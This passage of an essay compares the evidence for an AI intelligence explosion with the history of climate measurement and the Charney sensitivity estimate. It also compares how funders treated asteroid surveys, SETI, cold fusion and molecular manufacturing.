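In 1954 scientists at a conference in Stockholm called for regular measurements of carbon dioxide in the air, and Scandinavian institutions set up 15 stations. *Money for Keeling* (2024), a history from the American Institute of Physics, reports that the readings varied from place to place and day to day, because a factory, a forest or a flock of sheep could change the air passing the instrument. One expert found it "almost hopeless" to get a reliable figure this way.

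Charles David Keeling, a young chemist in California, built a much more precise instrument, took it into the wilderness and kept measuring the same level of carbon dioxide. His supervisor had asked for money from a foundation that car and oil companies had set up to study smog in Los Angeles. The application mentioned that a change in carbon dioxide might one day matter to civilization, but AIP doubts that this influenced the decision. It thinks no foundation or agency at the time had good reason to pay for research on the greenhouse effect, because the subject was obscure, speculative and unlikely to yield anything new without great effort. A reviewer who applied Sumpter's lower threshold would also have found no good reason to fund it.

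Keeling's next backers also had other interests. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know about isotopes in the air, partly because of its bomb tests. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme with both scientific and military motives, had so much money that a little could go to measuring carbon dioxide. NOAA's *Carbon Monitoring* (2007), a fact sheet from the US weather and ocean agency, records that its predecessor, the Weather Bureau, gave Keeling funds in 1957 to start measuring at the South Pole and on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Most of his senior colleagues thought his gas analysers were too expensive for measuring something that fluctuated so much. In 1960, with two full years of Antarctic data, he showed that carbon dioxide levels were rising.

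The intelligence explosion hypothesis is not behind where climate science was at the same age. It already has a model, several estimates of the main quantity and a rough calibration. But the history of climate science supports Sumpter's view of what makes a field advance. Two years of good readings did more to settle whether carbon dioxide was rising than the previous sixty years of argument.

### The Charney report and after

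In 1979 the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust the forecasts of warming. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days in Massachusetts. By then Keeling's series had risen from 314 to 334 ppm. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, described how the effects of a doubling add up:

1. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre. Laboratory measurements and satellite data supported the method, and the group trusted the figure to within 25 percent.
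2. A warmer Earth radiates more heat. If nothing else changes, it balances the extra 4 watts after warming by about 1 °C.
3. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. This raises the warming to about 2 °C.
4. Snow and ice shrink, so the surface reflects less sunlight. The likely value is now 2.4 °C.
5. Clouds could add to the warming or reduce it. The group called the modelling of clouds "one of the weakest links".

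They based their final estimate on computer models of the whole atmosphere. They had five sets of results from two American government laboratories. Only one set had been published; one came from a research proposal, one from an unpublished manuscript, and two from private communications. The group took 2 °C from one laboratory as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from the other as an upper bound. They then extended the range by 0.5 °C at the bottom and 1 °C at the top, giving 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C as the most probable value. They admitted that the bounds were "at best informed guesses".

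The estimate has matched later warming well. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* reports that carbon dioxide rose by about 21 percent over the next four decades and the temperature by about 0.66 °C, which fits a warming of about 2.5 °C per doubling. The close match is partly luck, because other greenhouse gases and air pollution also affected the temperature, and Charney and colleagues had warned that the oceans could delay the warming by decades. Still, a forecast of negligible warming would have been wrong.

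The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses the research, adopted the same range in its first report in 1990, according to Sousounis (2020). That report found the observed warming small enough that natural variation could explain it. The second report, in 1995, cautiously detected a human influence. In 2021 the sixth assessment called that influence unequivocal and gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The panel's authors volunteer, and governments pay a few million Swiss francs a year for its meetings and small staff, but the satellites, ships and supercomputers used in the underlying research cost billions.

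Between 1979 and 2013, scientists became far more certain that people were warming the planet, but their range for how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause hardly narrowed. Scientists can be sure that an effect exists without knowing its size well, and in this case feedback makes the size hard to estimate.

### The feedback formula

Suppose that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.2 °C without any feedback, and that every degree of warming causes a further f degrees. If f is 0.6, the first 1.2 °C brings another 0.72 °C, which brings another 0.43 °C, and so on. The terms shrink, and their sum is:

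warming = no-feedback warming ÷ (1 − f) = 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 3 °C

The loop gain, f, is how much of a change comes back after one trip round the loop. The same formula, with k in place of f, gives the limit of 200 neutrons for the nuclear pile when k is one half.

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, used this formula to explain why the range has been so hard to narrow. In one set of models they cite, water vapour and the related change in how air cools with height contribute 0.42 to f, clouds 0.17, and snow and ice 0.11. These add up to 0.70, which implies a warming of 4 °C. Together, the contributions add more warming than the sum of what they would add separately. The first alone would raise the warming from 1.2 °C to about 2.1 °C, and the other two without it would raise it to about 1.7 °C.

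Errors in f matter more as f approaches 1, because the formula divides by 1 − f. If f is 0.3, an error of 0.1 either way puts the warming between 1.5 and 2 °C. If f is 0.6, the same error puts it between 2.4 and 4 °C, and if f is 0.8, between 4 and 12 °C. Roe and Baker show that the formula multiplies an error in f by roughly the square of 1 ÷ (1 − f), which is nine when feedback triples the warming.

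The errors are also lopsided. If f is 0.1 higher than estimated, warming differs from the estimate by more than if f is 0.1 lower, so the probabilities have a long tail towards very large warming. Better research on the parts removes less of this tail than one might expect. If f has a central value of 0.65 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 0.20, Roe and Baker's formula gives an 18 percent chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C. Halving the standard deviation to 0.10 leaves that chance at 18 percent, but reduces the chance that f is high enough for more than 8 °C from 16 percent to 2 percent.

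Roe and Baker expected the next IPCC range to be similar to the 2007 range, and they were right about the 2013 report. The 2021 assessment narrowed the range because it also used observed warming and evidence from ancient climates. Scientists can use this evidence to estimate the total response directly, without adding up uncertain feedbacks.

### A loop gain above one

All credible estimates of f for today's climate are below 1. Roe and Baker dismiss values of 1 or more as an "unphysical, catastrophic runaway feedback". Under the intelligence explosion hypothesis, f for AI research would be in that range.

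Requiring a loop gain above 1 does not make the hypothesis absurd, since the nuclear pile in Chicago had one and so does an epidemic in its early weeks. Climate scientists can reject such values because the Earth has stayed habitable through many disturbances, but nobody has observed AI research without human labour for long enough to know whether it stabilises.

For fully automated research, r is the loop gain, because each doubling of software efficiency leads to r further doublings. If r is below 1 and the company also keeps adding chips, the Jones model leads to a formula like the one for the climate. In the long run, software efficiency grows r times as fast as the research input. The research input, in turn, grows at the rate of the chips plus the rate of software efficiency itself. Solving for the latter gives:

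growth of software efficiency = r × growth of chips ÷ (1 − r)

Without the feedback, the growth would be r times the growth of chips, so the feedback again divides the result by 1 minus the loop gain. The last column below assumes that the number of chips doubles every year and that there are no other bottlenecks.

| Loop gain | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | Doublings of software efficiency per year |
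|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 °C | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 3 °C | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 6 °C | 4 |
| 0.9 | 12 °C | 9 |
| 0.96 | 30 °C | 24 |
| 1 or more | no stable value | keeps rising |

The estimate of r from OpenAI's growth was 0.96, in a part of the table where small errors in r make a large difference. If the true value is 0.90, the long-run pace is 9 doublings a year instead of 24. If it is 1.01, there is no steady pace. A common estimate of growth in recent years is threefold a year, or about 1.6 doublings, so even a loop gain of 0.9 would eventually multiply the pace more than fivefold. This acceleration would take years to build up and would not sustain itself without new chips, and physical limits might end it first. Still, a value of r slightly below 1 is less reassuring than the threshold implies.

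Uncertainty weakens the AI forecast more than the climate forecast. Charney's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C corresponds to values of f between 0.2 and 0.73. Every value in that wide range means appreciable warming, and even an f of zero would leave 1.2 °C. Charney and colleagues could therefore be confident in their main conclusion while they were still guessing at the effect of clouds. The estimates of r from OpenAI's figures fall on both sides of 1, so the main conclusion about AI is in doubt.

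### How far the parallel holds

The first steps of the climate argument rest on physical laws, which will not change as the Earth warms. People can still misapply those laws. Charney and colleagues mention a report from the same year that put the heating from doubled carbon dioxide at 6 to 8 watts per square metre, up to twice the correct value, but anyone could find that mistake by doing the calculation properly. By contrast, the exponents in the Jones model, λ and β, describe how research has gone in the past, and no law keeps them constant.

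The closest thing in climate science to estimates of r is the treatment of clouds. Individual clouds are too small for the models to represent, so modellers adjust a few quantities until the simulated cloud cover looks right. Charney and colleagues warned that a model tuned to today's clouds may still respond wrongly to more carbon dioxide. An estimate of r has the same weakness, because it is fitted to the progress that human researchers made with growing budgets and may not hold for a company where machines do the research. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion also rely more heavily on such estimates than climate forecasts rely on the treatment of clouds.

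Climate scientists can also check their models against the past. Carbon dioxide was around 200 ppm in the ice ages and around 280 ppm in the warm periods between them, according to the Scripps CO2 Program. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, describes a reconstruction by Judd and colleagues that goes back to much hotter climates with little or no ice on land. The researchers were surprised to find the same relation between carbon dioxide and temperature in those climates as in colder ones. People studying the intelligence explosion have no earlier period in which machines did the research. The nearest substitutes are economic growth and the history of computer chips, but people did nearly all the thinking in both.

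A third difference is the number of independent groups. The Charney estimate used models that two laboratories had built separately. The models gave different results for high clouds over the tropics, which gave a rough idea of the error. Today dozens of groups run climate models. Estimates of r for AI come from only a few researchers, who use overlapping methods and partly the same data. Whitfill, for example, worked on the best-known estimates, on the study of compute bottlenecks and on the paper with the 15 percent threshold. These researchers' work may be good, but agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than agreement between the two laboratories was. In this respect the field in 2026 is somewhat behind climate modelling in 1979.

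Access to data differs even more. Keeling published his readings, and a sceptic can measure the air independently. Rock-Torcivia explains that two programmes now measure carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa with separate instruments and methods, so that each can expose the other's errors. The equivalent numbers for AI are the amount of compute that goes to experiments, the share that runs AI researchers, and the speed of research with and without AI. The companies hold these numbers and choose which to release. Outsiders cannot, for example, repeat the survey behind Anthropic's reported fourfold gain in productivity.

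Both fields extrapolate beyond what anyone has observed. RealClimate (2024), a blog by climate scientists, acknowledges this about the climate of 2050 and 2100. It explains that a program that learns only from past records can forecast tomorrow's weather, which stays within the range of those records, but not the climate at the end of the century, which requires a model of the physical causes. The same argument is a problem for anyone who relies on r, because r is fitted to past records with very little theory of why research gets harder.

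A commenter named Emil made a related objection under Häggström's post. The temperatures predicted for 2100 are plainly possible, he wrote, because Sweden gets them briefly every year, but nobody has ever met the kind of intelligence an explosion would produce. The objection works against the demanding versions of the hypothesis but has less force against a tenfold speed-up, which requires many tireless researchers but no new kind of mind.

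Häggström's comparison therefore achieves his main aim. Arrhenius's hypothesis was scientific in 1896, long before anyone could check a projection, and a conditional claim about AI research can be scientific for the same reason. But the comparison gives no reason for confidence in the claim. People trust climate projections because physical laws, past climates, rival groups and public measurements all support them, and the intelligence explosion has little such support so far. More may not come with time, since many hypotheses from 1896 never got any.

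### Paying for the measurements

Häggström asked future funders to remember how little his subject received, and estimated that climate research received at least 1,000 times as much. Sumpter replied that 1,000 was a small number, because the probability of a model tends to fall exponentially as data become scarcer. This reply mixes up two of the questions that the debate had begun to separate. A low probability may justify a low budget, but funding can also remedy a lack of data.

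Climate research was also cheap for a long time. In the late 1970s David Slade, an official at the US Department of Energy, helped draft a plan to raise annual spending on research into the greenhouse effect more than tenfold, to 20 or 30 million dollars. Spending was therefore under 3 million dollars a year, some eighty years after Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide warms the Earth. The plan included about 200,000 dollars a year for a worldwide network to measure carbon dioxide.

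Even such small sums were hard to keep, as AIP recounts:

- In November 1958 the money from the Geophysical Year was running out. A colleague, Hans Suess, gave up about 10,000 dollars meant for his own research so that Keeling could continue.
- In the early 1960s Congress cut the science budget. Keeling had to abandon the costly measurements in Antarctica, and Mauna Loa, which needed about 100,000 dollars a year, nearly closed. The instrument broke down in the spring of 1964, and the gap is still visible in his curve.
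- In the 1970s officials at the National Science Foundation told him that they would not pay for "routine monitoring" indefinitely. Someone asked him to separate the routine part of his work from the basic research. He did not reply.
- In 1981 the Reagan administration planned to end the Department of Energy's support. Representative Al Gore held a hearing, the press took an interest, and the programme survived.
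- In 2013 Keeling's son Ralph, who had taken over, appealed to the public on Twitter to pay his staff.

In that last crisis, a NOAA official explained that the agency could not simply absorb the Scripps stations, because a second network is valuable for being independent, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. The magazine's *"Keeling Curve" CO2-Monitoring Project Draws a Decent Donation* reports that Eric and Wendy Schmidt then gave a private grant of 500,000 dollars over five years.

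Keeling's project would have failed both of Sumpter's thresholds at different times. In 1954, the greenhouse effect had too little support for the project to qualify for funding. By the 1970s, everyone could guess that next year's reading would be slightly higher, so the result was too predictable to qualify. But the whole series was worth far more than any single reading, so thresholds applied to one study at a time undervalue measurements that have to run for decades.

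Even famous climate measurements can be threatened with funding cuts. In 2025 the Trump administration moved to defund the Mauna Loa observatory and the wider American network for greenhouse gases (UNSW, *Mauna Loa Observatory captured the reality of climate change*, 2025). It also told NASA staff to plan the end of a working satellite that measures carbon dioxide (Tangermann, *Former NASA Employee Issues Desperate Plea to Head of Agency*), though Congress later kept most of NASA's budget for 2026. The budget proposal for 2027 would again cut funding for Mauna Loa. The Senate's draft bill rejects the abolition of NOAA's research office and keeps funding about level (Gerard, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*, 2026), but it is not yet law.

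Other cuts have gone further. In June 2026, *Scientists lose critical climate monitoring in oceans along nation’s coastlines* (Hammerschlag, 2026) reported that the administration was dismantling a $386 million network of ocean sensors. Later that month, *One federal research network got a reprieve* (Mulkey, 2026) reported that Congress had rescued it. By early September, NOAA had awarded 229 grants, compared with an average of 891 by that date in other years, according to *NOAA issued 74% fewer grants in the US* (UA.News, 2026).

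An advantage of public data is that other people can continue the work when a government withdraws support. *Ex-NOAA employees re-create a valuable climate data site shut down by Trump* (Neuman, 2026) describes how former NOAA staff rebuilt a climate information site after the government closed it. The editors of a yearly report on the Arctic expect to publish it without NOAA, according to *NOAA is ending support for a key climate report* (KYUK, 2026), and the agency has promised to keep its past data public. If an AI company stopped reporting how it uses its compute, nobody outside the company could continue the series.

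Measurement can also win support from people who disagree about what it will show. William Happer, a physicist who believes that more carbon dioxide is good for the world, told Revkin, in *A Vital Challenge*, that he would maintain and improve every climate measuring system if he could. He added that such work is hard to fund because Congress asks, "Aren't you finished yet?" Häggström and Sumpter both wanted better data too, and neither would have had to change his position to support a grant for measuring how much AI speeds up research.

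Keeling's success is a biased sample, however, because historians write about the small project that changed a field and not about the many that led nowhere. One counterexample is the Scandinavian network from the same decade, which had the same aim, more stations and the backing of an international conference, but produced readings that were useless for studying global warming.

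## Comparing it with other hypotheses funded on thin evidence

Funders have also had to judge hypotheses that began with much less support than climate research, which could start from the physics of heat and air. Over the past half-century, people have asked governments to pay for searches for dangerous asteroids and for radio signals from other civilizations, experiments on nuclear fusion in a jar of water, and machines that build things molecule by molecule. The evidence was thin each time, but for different reasons.

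### Asteroid impacts

In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (1980), Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid struck the Earth about 65 million years ago and killed off the dinosaurs and many other species. Their main evidence was iridium, a metal that is scarce in the Earth's crust but more plentiful in meteorites. In rock from the time of the extinction, they found about 30 times the usual amount in Italy, 160 times in Denmark and 20 times in New Zealand. The editor of *Science*, who published the paper, told them that he had already published several explanations of the same extinction, so at most one could be right. They had no crater when the paper came out, but about ten years later geologists identified a buried one of the right age in Mexico.

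The paper described one ancient impact, but a funder needed to know the risk of another. *The Spaceguard Survey*, a 1992 NASA report requested by Congress, warned that an object more than one or two kilometres across could throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world, but it could only estimate how many such objects there were. NASA's *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report* (1995), by a group under the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, put the number above one kilometre at about 2,000, of which astronomers had found about 7 percent. Shoemaker's group estimated about one chance in a thousand that one of the undiscovered objects would hit the Earth within an average American's lifetime.

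Few people doubted that large asteroids sometimes hit planets, since the Moon is covered in craters. The case against a survey was that the danger was too remote to spend money on. David Morrison, a NASA scientist who had led the 1992 workshop, recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that hardly anyone outside one committee of the House of Representatives had supported the idea ten years earlier. He put each person's risk from a large impact at about one in a million per year, similar to the risk of one return flight. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro answered the objection in 1994, arguing that better estimates of the danger were worth having because they cost so little.

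In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark clouds about as large as the Earth. That month the House committee told NASA to catalogue, as far as practicable and within ten years, all comets and asteroids over one kilometre that cross the Earth's orbit. The collision did more to raise political support for a search than to change the estimated probability of an impact on Earth. It showed how much damage an impact can do, but astronomers learned little from it about how often one hits the Earth, which is a far smaller target than Jupiter.

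The 1992 workshop had recommended six new telescopes, which would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. By 1995 the Air Force had paid for much better electronic detectors, and Shoemaker's group asked for only $24 million over five years and about $3.5 million a year after that. They expected to find 60 to 70 percent of the large objects within a decade and over 90 percent five years later. At the existing budget of about $1 million a year, finding 90 percent would have taken until the middle of the 21st century.

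NASA did not provide the full sum. According to *Asteroids* (1998), a summary of a House hearing on 21 May 1998, NASA's Carl Pilcher testified that the agency had doubled the budget to $3 million and would find 90 percent of the large objects within a decade. Another witness thought the budget was still a third to a half too low. The chairman suggested that some of the $1.4 billion for Mission to Planet Earth, NASA's Earth-observation programme, might be better spent on asteroids. Chapman (1998), in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, complained that NASA refused to build a new telescope. He wanted Congress to treat the survey as a project with defined goals rather than as open-ended research.

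Morrison dated the 90 percent goal to 1995, while NASA's administrator, Bolden, dated it to 1998 in *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing*. Congress had asked for a complete catalogue in 1994, Shoemaker's group proposed 90 percent in 1995, and NASA committed to that figure in 1998.

The survey met its goal. By 2002 it was more than half complete, and astronomers had cut their estimate of the total to between 900 and 1,300. Bolden testified in 2013 that NASA had catalogued about 95 percent of the large objects and that none of them threatened the Earth in the foreseeable future.

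A follow-up went less well. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 percent of the objects over 140 metres by 2020, but did not provide the $800 million to $1 billion NASA thought it needed, according to *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says*. Physics Today's *NASA pushes for asteroid detection satellite* (2019) reported that the agency was far behind schedule in January 2019.

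### Signals from other civilizations

The physicists Cocconi and Morrison (1959), in *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, proposed that civilizations near other stars might be sending radio signals to the Earth and that astronomers could already detect them. (This was Philip Morrison, not the NASA scientist.) They admitted that no theory could reliably estimate how often planets form, life begins or scientific societies develop. Their argument ran roughly as follows:

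1. Stars that shine for billions of years can have planets, and two of the Sun's planets, "Earth and very probably Mars", support life.
2. One of these has recently produced a society capable of science.
3. Some such societies may last far longer than human history, so there are probably much older ones near some Sun-like stars.
4. They would expect science to develop near the Sun and would send signals at a frequency that every astronomer knows.
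5. The obvious choice is 1,420 megahertz, the natural radio emission of hydrogen, so a search should begin near that frequency with the closest suitable stars.

The evidence for older civilizations was a single example, the human one, and the remark about Mars has not held up. The last two steps were more useful because they turned a vague possibility into an observation someone could make. In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake tried that observation on two nearby stars and heard nothing.

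Cocconi and Morrison ended their paper by saying that the probability of success was hard to estimate, "but if we never search the chance of success is zero". This is true of every search, so it cannot help a funder choose between them. Their better argument was that the necessary equipment already existed.

NASA joined the search on a small scale and soon met opposition in Congress. In February 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave its plan a Golden Fleece award for wasteful spending. CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little* recounts that he accused the agency of exploiting the popularity of *Star Wars* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*. In 1981 he had the funding deleted. A reader's letter in Cosmic Search magazine reports that Proxmire relied heavily on the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that extraterrestrial intelligence does not exist. Tipler's objection was scientific,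 but much of the later opposition was ridicule. The Scientist's *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* reports that congressional staff blamed the "giggle factor", since a politician could easily get into the newspapers with a joke about little green men.

NASA nevertheless planned to spend about $115 million on the search over the 1990s. It began its main search on 12 October 1992, to survey the whole sky and about a thousand selected stars. Less than a year later, the Senate voted 77 to 23 to end it. AIP's *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993) puts the saving at $12.3 million out of an $87 billion bill, or about one dollar in 7,000. According to The Independent, Senator Richard Bryan, who proposed the cut, called the search a "great Martian chase" and complained that it had not yet caught a single little green man. But its supporters had not promised a signal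 within the first year of a ten-year search.

Private donors took over funding for part of the work. Reason's *E.T., Phone Earth* reports that the non-profit SETI Institute raised $4.4 million within three months, with large gifts from the founders of Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Intel. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner pledged $100 million over ten years for a much larger search. Nobody has confirmed a signal from another civilization.

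### Cold fusion

In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through a jar of heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Fusion normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. Each fusion reaction releases millions of times as much energy as a chemical one, so the discovery could have changed the world's energy supply.

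Unlike the people searching for signals, Pons and Fleischmann had a positive result, and other laboratories could try to repeat it with simple equipment. Many began within hours. The US Secretary of Energy asked for an expert panel, and the resulting report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), estimated that American laboratories had already spent several tens of millions of dollars on such experiments.

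Most of the laboratories had found no excess heat, and the rest had not found enough fusion products to account for it. Fusing deuterium to produce one watt of heat should also produce about a trillion atoms of tritium or helium every second, and some reactions should release neutrons as well. Pons and Fleischmann's neutron count was a billion times too low for the heat they reported. The panel added that fusion at room temperature would contradict everything physicists had learned about nuclear reactions in half a century.

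However, it could not declare the claim disproved. Even the strongest supporters agreed that the cells worked only sometimes, for reasons nobody knew, so they could blame any failed experiment on a bad cell.

Suppose one cell in ten works. The chance that fifty independent cells all fail is then 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent, so fifty failures are strong evidence against the claim. But if a supporter then decides that only one cell in a thousand works, the chance of fifty failures is 95 percent, and the same experiments are almost no evidence against it. Failures count against the claim only if supporters say beforehand how often they expect cells to work.

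The panel opposed special funding and special research centres, but it was sympathetic to "modest support for carefully focused and cooperative experiments" within the existing funding system. It did not name a sum. It said groups should exchange materials, use sealed cells that make heat easier to measure, and look for heat and fusion products in the same cell at the same time. The Department of Energy's *Approval of Department's Response to the Energy Research Advisory Board's Report* (1990) shows that officials recommended in March 1990 that the department accept the panel's main conclusions.

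The panel found the evidence unpersuasive but left open the possibility of a grant. It separated the question of whether a claim is probable from the question of whether a test of it is worth some funding, which Sumpter and Häggström had trouble doing.

Later results have not confirmed the original claim. Independent scientists who reviewed the Utah experiments found signs of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*. Greco (2021), in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, compares that review with a second government review in 2004, which reached much the same conclusions. In 2019 a group of about 30 researchers, with about $10 million from Google, reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. They had trouble packing as much deuterium into the metal as supporters think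 necessary, so supporters can still argue that even this careful work did not test the right conditions.

Small programmes continued. In 2023 ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, awarded $10 million to eight teams to try to settle the dispute. In 2025 a Canadian group that had grown out of Google's project reported raising the fusion rate in a palladium target by about 15 percent by loading the metal with extra deuterium. But the group caused the fusion by firing fast deuterium ions at the target, a method already known to work, and used vastly more energy than the fusion released. The experiment is respectable physics, but it does not confirm what Pons and Fleischmann claimed.

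### Molecular manufacturing

From 1981, the American engineer Eric Drexler argued that tiny machines could build large objects with every atom in its intended position, by holding molecules in place and joining them exactly where a designer wanted. Some supporters imagined such machines making computers or even buildings very cheaply. In December 2003 Congress ordered a study of a related technique, in which molecules arrange themselves. A committee of experts extended the study to Drexler's idea and published its conclusions in *Molecular Self-Assembly*, a chapter of the National Research Council's report *A Matter of Size* (2006).

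Drexler's supporters had calculations based on accepted science and a few encouraging experiments. Living cells already contain ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins. In 2004 Australian researchers placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. But nobody had built the tools that Drexler's machines would need in order to build anything else.

The committee also considered the trend in computer chips, which factories could then make with wires as narrow as 90 nanometres. If that width halved every five years, it would shrink to about 0.35 nanometres, the size of atoms, in about 40 years. But the committee warned that the silicon transistor would stop working before then and that companies might lose their reason to continue, so the trend was not a forecast.

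Some critics, among them the chemist Richard Smalley, thought the machines impossible. The committee had more modest doubts. An assembly process that cannot correct mistakes fails once an object has too many parts. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, an object with a million parts comes out perfect 37 percent of the time, and one with ten million parts only about once in 22,000 attempts. Living cells and ordinary factories avoid this problem by sorting parts and correcting errors. Supporters expected their machines to do the same but had not shown it in experiments.

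The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such machines might become. It also could not say which line of research was most likely to succeed. It compared the field with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which was decades ahead of its time, and with studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It recommended funding investigators who could produce "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision", but did not name a sum.

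Critics might call this circular, since a research group often needs money before it can demonstrate anything. The committee partly answered this objection by suggesting small proof-of-principle studies whose results would be useful in their own right. For example, a reliable method for placing one kind of molecule would be useful even if it never led to a factory.

Advocates of molecular manufacturing disagreed about how much the government was supporting them. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented the report as encouraging. Another supporter complained in *The New Atlantis* that Congress had wanted some of its nanotechnology money to go to molecular manufacturing, but virtually all of it had gone to more ordinary research on small structures.

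Twenty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory. Chemists and biologists have learned to make simple molecular machines and design new proteins, and both achievements have won Nobel Prizes, but this progress in the general direction came by other routes. Because so little money went to Drexler's own proposal, the lack of a working factory is weaker evidence against its feasibility than thirty years of failed cells are against cold fusion.

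### What separates the four cases

The stakes were high for all four hypotheses, so they do not explain why funders treated them so differently. An asteroid could end civilization, a signal might change how people see their place in the universe, and cold fusion or molecular factories could have transformed the economy. If stakes alone justified a grant, all four would have qualified for large ones. Häggström's argument that the future of humanity may depend on an intelligence explosion therefore needs other support.

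| Case | Plausible beforehand? | Cost of a test | Speed of the answer | Stakes | Could a null result end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids | Yes, impacts had happened before | $24 million for the first five years | 10 to 15 years | Survival of civilization | Yes, once the catalogue was nearly complete |
| Signals | Nobody could say | $12.3 million a year | No date | Contact with another civilization | No, there was always more sky to search |
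| Cold fusion | Hardly, it contradicted nuclear physics | Little per experiment | Months, if the cells had been consistent | Abundant energy | Only if supporters fixed a success rate first |
| Molecular manufacturing | In parts | Little for first steps, unknown for the whole | Decades | Very cheap production | Only for particular steps |
| Intelligence explosion | In parts | Little for measurements, vast for full automation | Months or years for parts | Very large, for good or ill | Only for a version with a deadline |

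Sumpter's threshold would not account for one advantage of the asteroid survey. A large asteroid was very unlikely to strike within a century, but it was almost certain that such asteroids exist and sometimes strike. With signals and molecular factories, nobody knew whether the underlying process existed at all. A funder who asks only for "the probability of the hypothesis" may confuse uncertainty about whether an event will happen with uncertainty about whether the process behind it exists. On Pigliucci's continuum, the asteroid hazard was ordinary science even though the disaster was unlikely.

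A null result was also much more useful in the asteroid survey than in the search for signals. Suppose the chance of an impact from an unknown object is one in a thousand. If astronomers find 90 percent of the objects and none is on course for the Earth, the chance falls to about one in ten thousand. Now suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that detectable signals exist, and a search has a 1 percent chance of finding them if they do. If the search finds nothing, the estimate falls only to 9.9 percent.

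A search for signals still has value, since a single success would be momentous. But its managers cannot tell Congress each year how much of the problem they have solved, as the asteroid hunters could. Politicians can therefore always cite the absence of a signal as a failure, and supporters as a reason to keep looking.

### Which features the intelligence explosion shares

The hypothesis most resembles molecular manufacturing. Supporters of both reason from accepted science to a system that nobody has built, and each step of the argument looks more secure than the whole argument. In both, the first product is supposed to help make the next, so small errors in the assumptions can change the conclusion entirely. A committee that applied the 2006 standard to the intelligence explosion would probably decline to predict the outcome and offer to fund experiments on the individual steps.

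Since then, a partial version of the intelligence explosion's central process has begun to work, while molecular manufacturing still has no equivalent. AI companies already use AI systems in their research, and investigators can measure whether this speeds up the work. The companies will continue without a research council's help, so a council has to decide whether to fund independent measurements of steps they are already taking, rather than whether to fund the first steps, as it did for molecular manufacturing.

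No known law rules out a tenfold acceleration of AI research, whereas cold fusion contradicted much of nuclear physics. But supporters of either hypothesis can explain away a null result. Believers in cold fusion can blame a bad cell, and supporters of an intelligence explosion can blame this year's systems unless they commit beforehand to how large the acceleration will be and when it will happen.

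The cold fusion panel's advice about measurement also applies here. Heat on its own was weak evidence because fusion should also have produced particles. Staff reports that AI makes them four times as productive are similarly weak evidence on their own. If the gain is real and not lost in bottlenecks elsewhere, the company's algorithms should also improve faster than its growth in staff and hardware can explain. A study that measured both reported productivity and algorithmic improvement in the same company over the same period could catch a mismatch.

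The intelligence explosion hypothesis has stakes as large as those of asteroid impacts, but findings about it would not stay accurate for as long. Morrison told Congress that asteroids "do not alter their orbits capriciously", so astronomers who have found one can predict its path for decades. The returns to research, r, can change from year to year, so researchers would have to keep measuring them, as Keeling did with carbon dioxide.

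Unlike searching for asteroids or alien signals, fully testing the intelligence explosion hypothesis could cause the event being investigated. The only complete test of whether fully automated AI research accelerates is to automate it fully, which could set off the explosion that people fear. Sumpter's ordinary loop of prediction and experiment is therefore safe only for testing the hypothesis's separate premises. This gives a council reason to favour those tests over a full demonstration, and to want their results before companies run the full test themselves.

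### The bias in choosing historical cases

People remember these four because of how they turned out or the quarrels they caused. A supporter of research on the intelligence explosion will naturally cite asteroids, and an opponent cold fusion. Both choose their example knowing how it turned out, but nobody knows yet how the intelligence explosion hypothesis will turn out.

Suppose a council funded 500 speculative projects. Five changed their fields, five ended in embarrassment, and the other 490 each produced a few competent papers that nobody reads today. A historian who knew only the ten famous projects would conclude that half were great successes and half were embarrassments, when the true rate of each was 1 percent. The four cases here can therefore show how a particular kind of project goes right or wrong, but not how often speculative research succeeds.

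They are also unusually well documented. All four became public business in the United States and produced reports, hearings or votes, whereas most speculative proposals end with a short letter from a funder. The verdicts also depend on when they are made. In 1979 there was little evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, and in the spring of 1989 cold fusion looked to many people like the discovery of the century.

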